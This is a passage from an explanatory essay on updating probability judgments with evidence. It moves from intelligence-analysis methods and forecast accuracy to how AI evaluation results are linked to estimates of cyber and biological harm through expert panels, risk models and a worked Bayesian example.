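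When the trials' early reports printed analysts' names beside the calculated lines, some analysts adjusted their ratings to get the result they wanted. The organisers made those lines anonymous and added a separate chart where analysts could publish their hunches under their own names. They also replaced any conditional probability of zero with a very small number, because a single zero rules out a hypothesis regardless of later evidence.

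### Evidence that ages, goes missing or may be false

Evidence about a government's intentions loses value as the government reconsiders them. Zlotnick suggests that when an item of evidence first arrives, the analyst could set how quickly it loses value.

A simple model illustrates such a rate. Suppose a sign with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises the probability of an attack from 20% to 50%. Each month there is a 20% chance that the government reconsiders its policy from scratch, which returns the probability to 20%. After three months, the chance that the old policy still stands is 0.8³, or 51%, and the probability of an attack is 0.51 × 50% + 0.49 × 20%, or about 35%. The sign then has the same effect as a new sign with a likelihood ratio of 2.2, and this equivalent ratio falls to about 1.5 after six months.

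The Middle East reports used a cruder rule. Their question always concerned the next 30 days, so the organisers dropped old evidence altogether and recalculated from the starting probabilities, which they occasionally revised, using only items from a fixed recent period. Each item kept its full weight until it was dropped. A question with a fixed deadline needs different treatment because each quiet week leaves less time for the event to happen. Schweitzer suggests rating the passage of time as an item of its own.

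Analysts can easily leave the absence of events out of such a calculation, because nobody files a report that nothing happened. When it seemed necessary, Schweitzer added a question to the list, asking how likely it was that only these events would occur and be seen under each hypothesis. The chance of being seen matters because a lack of sightings is weaker evidence when collection may have failed. Suppose analysts would detect troop movements in 90% of months before an attack and in 40% of other months. A month with no detections then has a ratio of 0.10 / 0.60, which cuts the odds of an attack to a sixth. If there is a 50% chance that collection has failed and would show nothing either way, the ratio is 0.55 / 0.80, and the odds fall by less than a third.

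Unreliable sources create a circular problem. An analyst who doubts that the Soviet Union would send missiles to Cuba will also doubt a refugee who claims to have seen them, so the report can't change the analyst's mind. Zlotnick recommends leaving out the reliability rating for such reports and asking how much more likely refugees would be to tell such stories if missiles were on the way than if they were not. The analyst can then include the report in the calculation without deciding whether it is true.

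Some evidence influences the event being forecast. President Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union several times in 1962 against putting missiles in Cuba. He was more likely to give such warnings if there were signs that missiles were coming, so a mechanical use of Bayes' rule would raise the odds of missiles, even though the warnings were meant to lower them. For evidence of this kind, Zlotnick has the analyst imagine that the odds were even before the evidence and state what they would be after it. This gives a usable likelihood ratio, but it requires the analyst to make the overall judgment that the method was supposed to avoid.

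### Scoring only the evidence against

A simpler technique, analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), spread through intelligence agencies instead. Heuer developed it at the CIA. The analyst draws a table with hypotheses across the top and items of evidence down the side, rates how consistent each item is with each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent), and removes items that do not help distinguish between the hypotheses. The analyst then adds up only the negative ratings, and the hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks first.

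ACH is meant to counter *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. It became prominent after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken intelligence about Iraqi weapons. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) report in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* that a 2004 US law required analysts to use structured techniques. They suspect that ACH's scoring rule misapplies Karl Popper's idea that evidence can refute a theory but never prove it. Hardly any single report could refute "Iran is developing a nuclear weapon" the way one black swan refutes "all swans are white".

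Mandel and colleagues give an example with five items rated against two hypotheses. The last column is for comparing the ACH score with a likelihood ratio, and is based on the assumption that the ratings from −2 to +2 stand for probabilities of 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%.

| Hypothesis | Ratings of the five items | ACH score | Probability of all five items |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2, +2, +2, +2, −2 | −2 | 6.6% |
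| B | 0, 0, +1, 0, −1 | −1 | 2.3% |

ACH ranks B first because less evidence is inconsistent with it. But if the items are conditionally independent, the likelihood ratio is 2.8 in favour of A, because A strongly predicted four of the five items and B predicted almost nothing. ACH favours vague hypotheses, since little evidence can be inconsistent with them. It also doesn't use prior probabilities or define "consistent", so some analysts may take the word to mean the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis, and others the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence.

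### Trials of the technique

In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) tested ACH on 50 British analysts with an average of about 14 months' experience. Half of them, chosen at random, were trained in ACH and had to use it. The others worked as they liked. All of them had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, given the size of each tribe and how common 12 characteristics were in it. The third column of this table shows what the 12 characteristics imply if the analyst ignores the sizes of the tribes.

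| Tribe | Share of population | Probability ignoring tribe size | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 36% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 16% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 33% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 15% | 31% |

The man most resembles an Acanda, but Acandas are rare, so he is more likely to be a Conda. Conda was the choice of 36% of the analysts who used ACH and 33% of the control group, where guessing would have given 25%. Only 12% of the ACH group used the base rates, which were the sizes of the tribes, compared with 52% of the control group. Dhami and colleagues found that only five of the 25 ACH users had counted just the inconsistent evidence, as the technique requires. The experiment therefore tested ACH as people use it, but following every step would not have supplied the missing base rates.

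Mandel and colleagues analysed the probabilities that the same 50 analysts gave. On average, each probability was wrong by 26 percentage points in the ACH group and 21 in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. An analyst who had written 25% for every tribe would have been wrong by about 13 points. The errors were so large partly because the four probabilities, which should add up to 100%, added up to 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the control group. Analysts who used ACH were much better at rating which characteristics were informative, but this did not improve their probabilities.

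Two simple corrections applied to the analysts' answers afterwards worked better than the technique. Adjusting each analyst's four numbers to add up to 100% cut the average error by 35%. Averaging the adjusted numbers across all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61%. Much of the gain from averaging came from cancelling out extreme answers, and averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount. But averaging more analysts' numbers also ranked the tribes more accurately, which averaging more random numbers never did.

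The tribe exercise gave analysts exact percentages, which real cases seldom provide. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, used vaguer evidence. They asked 227 Canadian graduates, recruited online, to judge whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. In each of six cases, participants had a background check with a verdict such as "likely" and statements from two informants, with codes for reliability. Participants first gave the probability they attached to each word or code, so the researchers could compare their conclusions with what their own figures implied. ACH users were no more consistent than the control group on any measure, and both groups changed their minds less than their own figures justified. ACH users also tended to treat evidence that favoured neither hypothesis as if it favoured one.

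In 2016, Martha Whitesmith ran an experiment with a task closer to the failure that had made ACH popular. *The Efficacy of ACH in Mitigating Serial Position Effects and Confirmation Bias* (2020) describes the task as a disguised version of the case about Iraq's biological and nuclear weapons. According to Karvetski and Mandel, she found that ACH did not reduce confirmation bias or the undue influence of the order in which evidence arrives.

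These trials are small and mostly involve beginners or members of the public, so they can't rule out a modest benefit for experienced analysts, but they give no reason to expect one. ACH may still be useful as a record of who considered which evidence, which Fisk also valued in the Bayesian trial. Keeping that record does not require ACH's scoring rule.

### Training in counting cases

Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, tried teaching the calculation itself to 43 trainees at Canada's school for military intelligence. The trainees answered eight problems, took a short tutorial, and then answered eight matching problems. The tutorial taught them to turn percentages into counts of imaginary cases and arrange the counts in a tree.

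For each problem, trainees estimated the probabilities that a person belonged to group A and to group B. The two should add up to 100%. Their sum averaged 91% before the tutorial and 99% after it. The share of trainees who always chose the group they had rated more probable rose from 53% to 83%.

The gains were large for a brief lesson, but the experiment had no control group, and some of the improvement may have come from practice. The tutorial also told trainees that the two answers must add up to 100%. More important for warning, the two groups were equally common in all 16 problems, so a trainee who ignored base rates could still have answered all of them correctly. Mandel cites earlier experiments in which people taught with such trees did as well five weeks or three months later as they had right after the lesson.

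### How accurate real forecasts were

Laboratory problems do not show how well analysts forecast on their own subjects. Mandel and Irwin (2021) note in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations do not know, because they do not track it. One Canadian government unit did track it. Its 15 analysts covering the Middle East and Africa put numbers on their forecasts for internal use, choosing from nine values ranging from 0 to 10 out of 10. One forecast gave a probability of 1 in 10 ("very unlikely") that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months.

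Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 of these forecasts from March 2005 to December 2011. In 94% of cases the analysts had put the probability on the correct side of 50%. The average Brier score was 0.074, which they break down as follows:

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

The first number is the score a forecaster would get by always giving the overall frequency of the events. The second is the improvement from distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not, and the third is a penalty for probabilities that did not match how often the events occurred. The Brier skill score is 1 − 0.074 / 0.240, or 0.69, which is very good.

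The results are less reassuring about rare events. A reference score of 0.240 means that either about 40% or about 60% of the events happened, so few of the forecasts can have been about surprises on the scale of a sudden invasion. The nine allowed values also jumped from 0 to 10%, so analysts could not give a probability of 2%. About 16% of the original forecasts had no number, and about 20% of the numerical ones had no clear outcome, which made them too vague to score. Mandel and Barnes estimated that including the first group would have raised the Brier score to 0.097 and including the second to 0.090, both still good.

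The analysts were underconfident, unlike most experts who answer seed questions. Events they called 75% likely happened more often than that, and events they called 25% likely happened less often. The same caution appears in the Michigan experiments and supports Schweitzer's view that analysts' own opinions move too little. Mandel and Barnes found that raising the odds to the power of 2.2, which turns 3 to 1 into about 11 to 1, corrected most of the error. A simpler version kept the unit's nine values and changed 75% to 90%, 90% to 100% and 10% to 0.

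That last change would be dangerous in strategic warning. Grabo argued that a 10% chance of an attack on Pearl Harbor would have been reason enough to disperse the fleet, but with this correction commanders would have seen a forecast of zero. The correction improves accuracy on average because most events the unit gave a 10% chance did not happen, but the harm from one that did could exceed all the benefits. Mandel and Barnes tested the correction on the same forecasts they used to choose it, and they advise other organisations to study their own records before trying anything similar.

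### Putting probabilities into words

The Canadian unit removed the numbers before it sent reports to officials. Most agencies likewise use standard phrases, each with an official probability range. The US and British intelligence communities adopted scales of this kind.

| US term | Range | UK term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
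| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

Agencies adopted scales because readers, and even writers, disagree about what such words mean. In 1951 a US estimate called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA official, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. In 1961 US military planners thought the Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba had about a 30% chance of success. They wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", and he took this as encouragement.

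An official scale helps only readers who remember it. Printing the range next to the word would remove most of the doubt about its meaning, but the words would still be too imprecise to track a changing risk. On the US scale, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 can raise a probability from 56% to 79%, and the event is still "likely". A rise from 1% to 5% multiplies the odds by about five, yet both figures fall under "almost no chance".

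## How AI harm probabilities are tied to evaluation results

Researchers have mostly tried to judge in advance what a new AI model's test scores would mean for the chance of real harm. They ask experts how likely a harm would be if a model could do a particular task, then use that estimate once a model can do it.

### Five exercises and one step of an attack

Murray and colleagues, at the research organisation SaferAI, tried this in a pilot exercise published in March 2025. They described a criminal group that tricks its way into a large company's network, installs malware, and steals data or demands a ransom. The experts estimated the group's chance of success at only one step, creating and deploying the malware. Professional forecasters had put that chance at 25% for a group without AI.

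The indicator was Cybench, a set of 40 exercises in which the solver attacks or analyses deliberately flawed software to find hidden text. Each exercise has a first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took. The organisers picked five exercises and, for each, asked how likely the group was to succeed if this was the hardest exercise its AI model could solve. They used the IDEA protocol but allowed only 15 minutes per exercise, including five minutes for discussion.

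Seven of the twenty invited experts stayed to the end, and the organisers discarded the answers of two of them who had misread the question. The table shows the average final answers of the other five, three in group A and two in group B.

| Hardest exercise the model can solve | First solve time | Group A | Group B | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 26% | 27% |
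| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| Frog WAF | 330 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

Murray and colleagues conclude that the models of the time raised the chance of success to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest exercises would raise it to 40–65%. The two groups disagreed about what the exercises measure. Group A thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model this capable would help them a great deal, while group B thought that real malware development is much messier than a self-contained puzzle. If nothing else in the scenario changed, group A's 72% would nearly triple the expected harm, while group B's 38% would raise it by half. The combined 58% averages their views, and none of the five experts gave an answer near it.

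Two members of group A also gave a lower probability for Unbreakable than for Network Tools. That is inconsistent, because a model whose limit is Unbreakable can also solve easier exercises such as Network Tools. One of the two, who explained that Unbreakable was more tedious than creative, had apparently rated the exercise instead of the model. First solve time measures how hard an exercise is, which may have little to do with how useful it is to a criminal.

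Some participants felt that seeing the exercises in order of difficulty had pushed them to raise their estimate each time. They also asked how well the company was defended and how long the criminals had, details that were missing from the scenario.

### A whole attack as a calculation

In December 2025 the same organisation extended the approach from one step to whole attacks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate the expected harm from one kind of attack as

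expected yearly harm = attackers × attacks per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

The probability of success is the product of the steps' conditional probabilities, as it is along a path of an event tree. The analysts first estimate every factor for a world without AI, using crime statistics and past cases, and an expert reviews the figures. To test this review, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities sent to one reviewer, and he objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and it is easier to notice an altered figure than to know the correct one.

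Each factor then gets one benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) as its indicator. Over the two rounds of the IDEA protocol, experts estimate the factor's value at about five levels of capability, each defined by the hardest task a model can solve more than nine times in ten. A Monte Carlo simulation then uses one expert's answers at a time, so disagreement between experts widens the final distribution. A single scenario can take the experts up to a month of part-time work.

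The first application covered nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The nine experts judged one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small firm. It had ten factors, so it required 50 estimates from each expert.

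For the other eight scenarios, the team had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five invented specialists. Both the human experts and the simulated ones judged the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the human experts', but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The increase in total harm estimated by the human experts could be more than ten times as large. The estimates for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low.

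In two scenarios, the calculated harm was lower with current AI than without AI. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' view that current tools would hinder skilled attackers. It is also partly an artefact, because the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the lopsided no-AI estimates, which lowered the averages. The team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions.

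### Reading the estimate off the mapping

Once the experts have given their estimates, assessing a new model requires no further expert judgment. An analyst finds the hardest task the model can reliably solve and enters it in the Bayesian network, which recalculates the estimated harm. Suppose that task is an exercise with a first solve time of 287 minutes, halfway between the last two in the table. Linear interpolation between the pilot's averages for those two gives a 53% probability of successful malware. The nine scenarios set "current AI" in the same way, using the best scores that models had achieved by October 2025 on Cybench and on BountyBench, a set of real software flaws.

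The estimate is available at once and, as with a volcano network filled in before a crisis, the experts could not bias it towards a particular result. But only the score can change the estimate, so news that criminals are already using the model, or that firms have improved their defences, has no effect until someone revises the mapping. Models also don't solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty, so the analyst has to approximate a model's level.

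The mapping also gives the same harm estimate to every model that can solve the hardest task, even if some are much better than others. In 2024 GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench, and by late 2025 the best Claude model solved about 60%. Epoch AI, a research group, reports that when people compared Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, scores on many other benchmarks were close to the maximum. This hid how much better Mythos Preview was at turning software flaws into working attacks. Newer benchmarks revealed the gap, but experts would have to build a new mapping to use them in a harm estimate.

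An organiser could instead show experts everything known about a new model and ask them to estimate the yearly harm directly. Experts could then allow for reactions that the multiplication leaves out. If attacks become more profitable, more criminals will attempt them, and firms that lose money will spend more on defence. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation does not link the number of attackers to the chance of success. However, two experts asked directly may imagine quite different attacks, and their totals would not reveal this. Asking both ways would take more work, but a large gap between the answers would show that the breakdown had missed something important or that the experts had not thought their answers through.

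### When to ask the experts again

By September 2026 there was still no agreed rule for revising such estimates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts who could not agree how often to revise them. Participants generally agreed that a change in the evidence should prompt a revision, and that a fixed schedule was not enough. Possible triggers were a significantly more capable model, a new kind of attack campaign, a new evaluation result, or the failure of a core assumption. Participants also proposed recording the assumptions behind every estimate, so that whoever maintains it can see which ones a new report undermines.

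If every new evaluation result triggered an update, a panel that needs a month for one scenario would never finish. Some workshop participants doubted that the field had the resources to keep up. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes using past trials with human participants to train a statistical model that predicts, from benchmark scores, how much a new AI model would help people do harm. Researchers would run new trials only as spot checks or when the prediction passed a set level. This would save effort as long as the relationship between benchmark scores and real help stays the same across model generations, which the spot checks would have to test.

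### Biological risk with and without a capability

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute used a simpler design for biological risk, described in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters directly for the total annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. They estimated this risk first as things stood and then assuming that AI models had reached certain capabilities.

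*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5%, about five times the odds, when experts assumed that AI had several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test.

The two figures also limit how likely an expert can have thought the capabilities were. If q is the chance that models will have them by 2028, then

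overall risk = q × risk with the capabilities + (1 − q) × risk without them

An expert who puts the overall risk at 0.3% and the risk with the capabilities at 1.5% cannot consistently put q, the probability of the capabilities, above 20%. Even 20% requires assuming no risk without them. If the risk without them is 0.2%, q is about 8%. This assumes that the 0.3% baseline was meant as an overall forecast. Also, a panel's medians need not be consistent with each other, as one person's answers should be. But anyone who believed both figures expected the capabilities to arrive later, if at all.

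At least one of these capabilities may have arrived early. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites 2025 research in which leading models surpassed PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology laboratory protocols. But individual experts are a lower bar than a top team, and the 1.5% estimate assumed several capabilities together, so an official could not simply replace 0.3% with 1.5%. Conditional forecasts are hard to use when only some of their conditions hold, and the natural remedy is to ask the panel again.

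### A panel that judged twice

One panel has revised its harm probabilities after seeing the result of a laboratory trial rather than a benchmark. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Half the novices could use the internet, and the other half could also use AI models from mid-2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed.

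Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people before the results were known: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all respondents | 12% | 27% |
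| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The respondents also forecast the chance that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Three months later, 65 of them learned the trial's results and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, the same change that evidence with a likelihood ratio of about two thirds would produce.

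A modest change was reasonable. In groups of about 76, the actual percentages correspond to five successes without AI and four with it. Four or fewer successes would have been almost impossible if the true rate with AI had been 27%, so the trial was strong evidence against the median forecast. But if the true rate had been 10%, four or fewer would still have occurred about one time in ten, so the trial could not rule out a smaller benefit. It also tested models that would be three years old by 2028.

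The respondents' estimates differed from one another far more than they changed after the trial. In the first survey, a quarter of the respondents put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The range was much narrower in the second survey, but by then they had seen each other's forecasts as well as the results, so it isn't clear which narrowed it. Other news during those three months may also have influenced them, and could explain why nine people raised their estimates after learning that AI had helped less than expected.

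Parry and colleagues also asked the panel what it would conclude from future trials. If 25% of novices succeeded with newer models and only 5% without them, the panel's median estimate of the risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold gain in laboratory success would only slightly more than double the estimated risk, presumably because an outbreak also requires either an accident or someone who wants to cause one. Like SaferAI's mapping, these answers link evaluation results to risk estimates, and repeating the trial would show whether the panel revises its estimate as it said it would.

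The trial also suggests that written tests can poorly predict how much models help in practice. In 2025 leading models outperformed specialists on a written test of assistance with virology protocols, yet models of about the same age gave novices no measurable advantage in the lab. The panel lowered its estimate after seeing the trial, although the test result alone would have been a good reason to raise it.

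A panel can answer several rounds of questions without tying its estimates to evaluation results. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a three-round study of 272 experts in late 2025. If developers and governments carried on as usual, the experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If developers and governments took practical precautions, only five risks exceeded 10%. An official could not tell from a new test score which of these two scenarios applies, so the score would leave both sets of estimates unchanged.

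### Capability forecasts change more often

Researchers revise their estimates of what AI can do much more often than their estimates of harm. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures computer security tasks by how long a human expert would need to do them, and tracks the length of task that the best models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing nearly threefold in a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did significantly better than that trend predicted. AISI does not yet know whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

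A trend like this is easy to revise because each new model adds a point to the curve and shows how far off the last estimate was. Forecasts of harm are harder to revise because a year without a catastrophic epidemic is very weak evidence for a forecast of 0.3% over one of 1.5%. After learning the results, most forecasters in the Active Site survey cut their forecasts of how novices with AI would do in later trials, to a median of 7% for 2026 and 11% for 2030. Fewer than half of the forecasters lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak.

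### Thresholds instead of probabilities

Developers' safety frameworks typically require them to decide whether a new evaluation result crosses a threshold, but not to update a probability of harm. Murray and colleagues describe the usual practice as a set of "if-then" rules. If an evaluation shows that a model has reached a certain level of dangerous capability, the developer must take certain precautions, which can include stronger security or a pause in deployment. Jackson and colleagues add that the thresholds are mostly expressed in words, such as "meaningful uplift" in creating a biological weapon, so someone still has to judge whether a result meets them.

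The practical advantage is that a developer can apply the rule without settling a 200-fold disagreement about the risk of an epidemic. But a result just short of the threshold changes nothing, even if it doubles the probability of harm. Nobody has estimated the harm with and without the precautions, so nobody can calculate whether they are sufficient.

Some official rules go beyond capability thresholds. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, defines catastrophic risk by its consequences (more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to estimate and model the most serious risks with "state of the art" methods. It doesn't define those methods, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what they are.

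Jackson and several co-authors have proposed combining the two approaches by using a Bayesian network to calculate the probability that an AI-enabled cyber threat exceeds a set level of harm. They would require an audit or a pause when that probability passes a limit, so a new evaluation result would produce both a revised probability and a decision. The network can include defences as well as attacks, but its probability tables grow very quickly as causes are added, and experts would have to fill in many of them with little data to guide them.

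## Which practices carry over to AI, and under what conditions

Each practice that volcanologists and intelligence analysts developed depends on conditions in their field. For example, seed questions need answers that will be known soon, and forecast scores need enough outcomes to average over. AI meets some of these conditions better than volcanoes do, because a developer can soon test the same model again, but it meets others much worse, because the harms that worry officials most have never happened.

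### Two links to judge

The sulphur dioxide above a crater comes from the same magma that may erupt. A high score on a virology test comes from a capability, which harms nobody until someone obtains the model, wants to cause an epidemic and manages the steps where a model is little help. An analyst therefore has to judge two links. The *measurement link*, from score to capability, is how much more probable the score is if the model has the capability than if it does not. The *harm link*, from capability to harm, is how probable the harm is within a year with the capability and without it. Together they give:

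P(harm | score) = P(capability | score) × P(harm | capability) + P(no capability | score) × P(harm | no capability)

Volcanologists face a milder form of this problem, because rising magma often stalls. They can learn from many past cases in which magma stalled or erupted, and the physics stays the same from one crisis to the next. What criminals do with a new AI capability depends on their own decisions and other people's defences, and there may be no earlier case to learn from.

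Forecasters seem to treat the two links differently. After Active Site's laboratory trial, respondents surveyed by Parry and colleagues lowered their forecasts of novices' ability to reconstruct a virus much more than their forecasts of an outbreak.

Murray and colleagues quote a formula from Wisakanto and colleagues that divides the harm link further. It multiplies together the probability that a capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it, and the probability that the misuse causes harm. This helps because different people know about each factor. The product covers only harm that involves the capability, so the analyst still has to add the harm that would occur without it.

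### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Before any test, an analyst gives a new model a 30% chance of having a dangerous capability. A model with the capability passes a test 90% of the time and a model without it 30% of the time, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 3. The probability of a defined harm within a year is 4% if the model has the capability and 1% if it doesn't.

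Before the test, the probability of harm is 0.3 × 4% + 0.7 × 1%, or 1.9%. A pass raises the odds of the capability from 3:7 to 9:7, which is a probability of 56%. The probability of harm then rises to 0.56 × 4% + 0.44 × 1%, or 2.7%.

| Evidence | Probability of the capability | Harm probability for the year |
|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 30% | 1.9% |
| One fail | 6% | 1.2% |
| One pass | 56% | 2.7% |
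| Two passes, treated as independent | 79% | 3.4% |
| Two passes on near-duplicate tests | 61% | 2.8% |
| Capability certain | 100% | 4.0% |

The pass triples the odds that the model has the capability but multiplies the odds of harm by only about 1.4. An official who hears that a result is "three times as likely from a dangerous model" could easily overestimate how much it raises the risk to the public.

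Suppose the developer then runs a second test much like the first, and the model passes again. If the analyst treats the second test as independent and multiplies by 3 again, the harm probability reaches 3.4%. But a model that passed the first test without having the capability, perhaps because its training data contained similar questions, will probably pass the second for the same reason. If, among models that passed the first test, 96% of those with the capability and 80% of those without it pass the second, the second pass has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, and the harm probability rises to 2.8%. Volcanologists make the same mistake when they count earthquakes and uplift from one slipping fault as separate evidence.

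Passing more tests cannot raise the harm probability above 4%, the figure for a model certain to have the capability. To go higher, the analyst needs evidence about how likely the capability is to lead to harm. Suppose some experts put the probability of harm from a model with the capability at 1.5% and others put it at 10%. After one pass, their estimates are 1.3% and 6.1%, nearly a fivefold difference, while the difference between a fail and a pass is only a little more than twofold. Research on attackers and defences would then be more useful to officials than another test of the model.

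### Likelihoods judged in advance

Experts who fill in a volcano network before a crisis cannot bias their answers towards a result they want. They need to know what kind of evidence to expect, which is easier in AI than in volcanology because the evaluators choose the test, set the pass mark and know when the result is due. Judging in advance also protects experts against giving too much weight to a recent, high-profile failure, an error that *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes.

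The experts' answers must also still hold when the evidence arrives, and the record for AI is less encouraging on this point. In the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the biological risk study, the experts' median estimate of the risk is 1.5% a year if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most participants did not expect AI to do so well until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

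If those advance judgments had still held, informed estimates should then have risen to about 1.5%. But the panel that Parry and colleagues surveyed later in 2025 gave a median of 0.3%. The two panels had different members, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but the second question was slightly broader, which should, if anything, have raised the median.

Experts who imagined AI matching top virologists were probably picturing models of the 2030s, which would be better at everything else too. When o3 matched the virologists early, those other improvements had not arrived. An organiser can reduce this problem by asking about the two links separately. Asking how often a model *without* the practical capability would pass makes experts consider that the test may be easier than it looks. The organiser should also specify in the question when the result arrives.

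Repeating the laboratory trial would test advance judgments of this kind. The panel put the risk of an outbreak at 0.7% if the success rate was 25%, and at 1.3% if it was 50%. If the same people gave a very different estimate once they knew the result, that would be a warning against relying on such tables.

### Seed questions with quick answers

Volcanologists struggle to write good seed questions because few of the quantities they care about become known in time. AI evaluations make many such questions possible. An organiser can ask what score the next model will get, or how many novices will finish a task, and have the answer within weeks.

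Parry and colleagues used 12 questions with known answers in much this way, with a scoring rule that rewards accurate, narrow ranges. The best-scoring fifth of respondents were ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.18% before they saw the trial's results and 0.10% afterwards, compared with 0.3% and 0.2% for all respondents. Relying on the best scorers would have changed the median estimate by a factor of two at most, whereas the middle half of all respondents' first estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%.

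Twelve questions may also be a weaker test than they seem, because if most of them concerned the same trial, anyone who overestimated novices in general would have missed several at once. The differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant, so excluding virologists from the next panel would be rash.

More seriously, these questions mainly test judgment about the measurement link. Someone who can predict how novices will do in a laboratory may be unable to estimate how many people want to start an epidemic. To test judgment about the harm link, an organiser could ask about smaller, more frequent harms, such as the number of ransomware attacks on hospitals in the next quarter. Skill at such questions might not extend to catastrophes, but they at least concern actual harms rather than test scores.

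### Expiry dates for scores and for harm

New Zealand's volcanologists used shorter time windows when a volcano became more active, because an estimate for a changing volcano soon goes out of date. A finished AI model does not change in this way, so the score from a sound test may stay accurate for years. The probability of harm can still go out of date, because someone may find a way round the safeguards or users may learn to get more out of the model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that AI models working alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests that the novices had much to learn about using the models.

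The release of new models every few months causes more trouble than any of this. The 1.9% in the invented example is based on the same model staying in use all year. Suppose its successor is due in six months and has a 70% chance of having the capability. The probability of harm is then 1.9% a year for the first half and 3.1% a year for the second, or about 2.5% for the whole year. The analyst should raise the estimate as soon as the release date is known, without waiting for a test result.

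A panel cannot meet for every release, because one scenario in SaferAI's exercises could take experts up to a month of part-time work. Between meetings, an analyst can apply the measurement link to each new score within a day, as long as the test still separates capable models from others. The panel needs to return only for the harm link, perhaps every six months and whenever there is evidence of a new kind of attack. Every harm probability should be published with a list of the models it covers, so that readers can see when it no longer applies.

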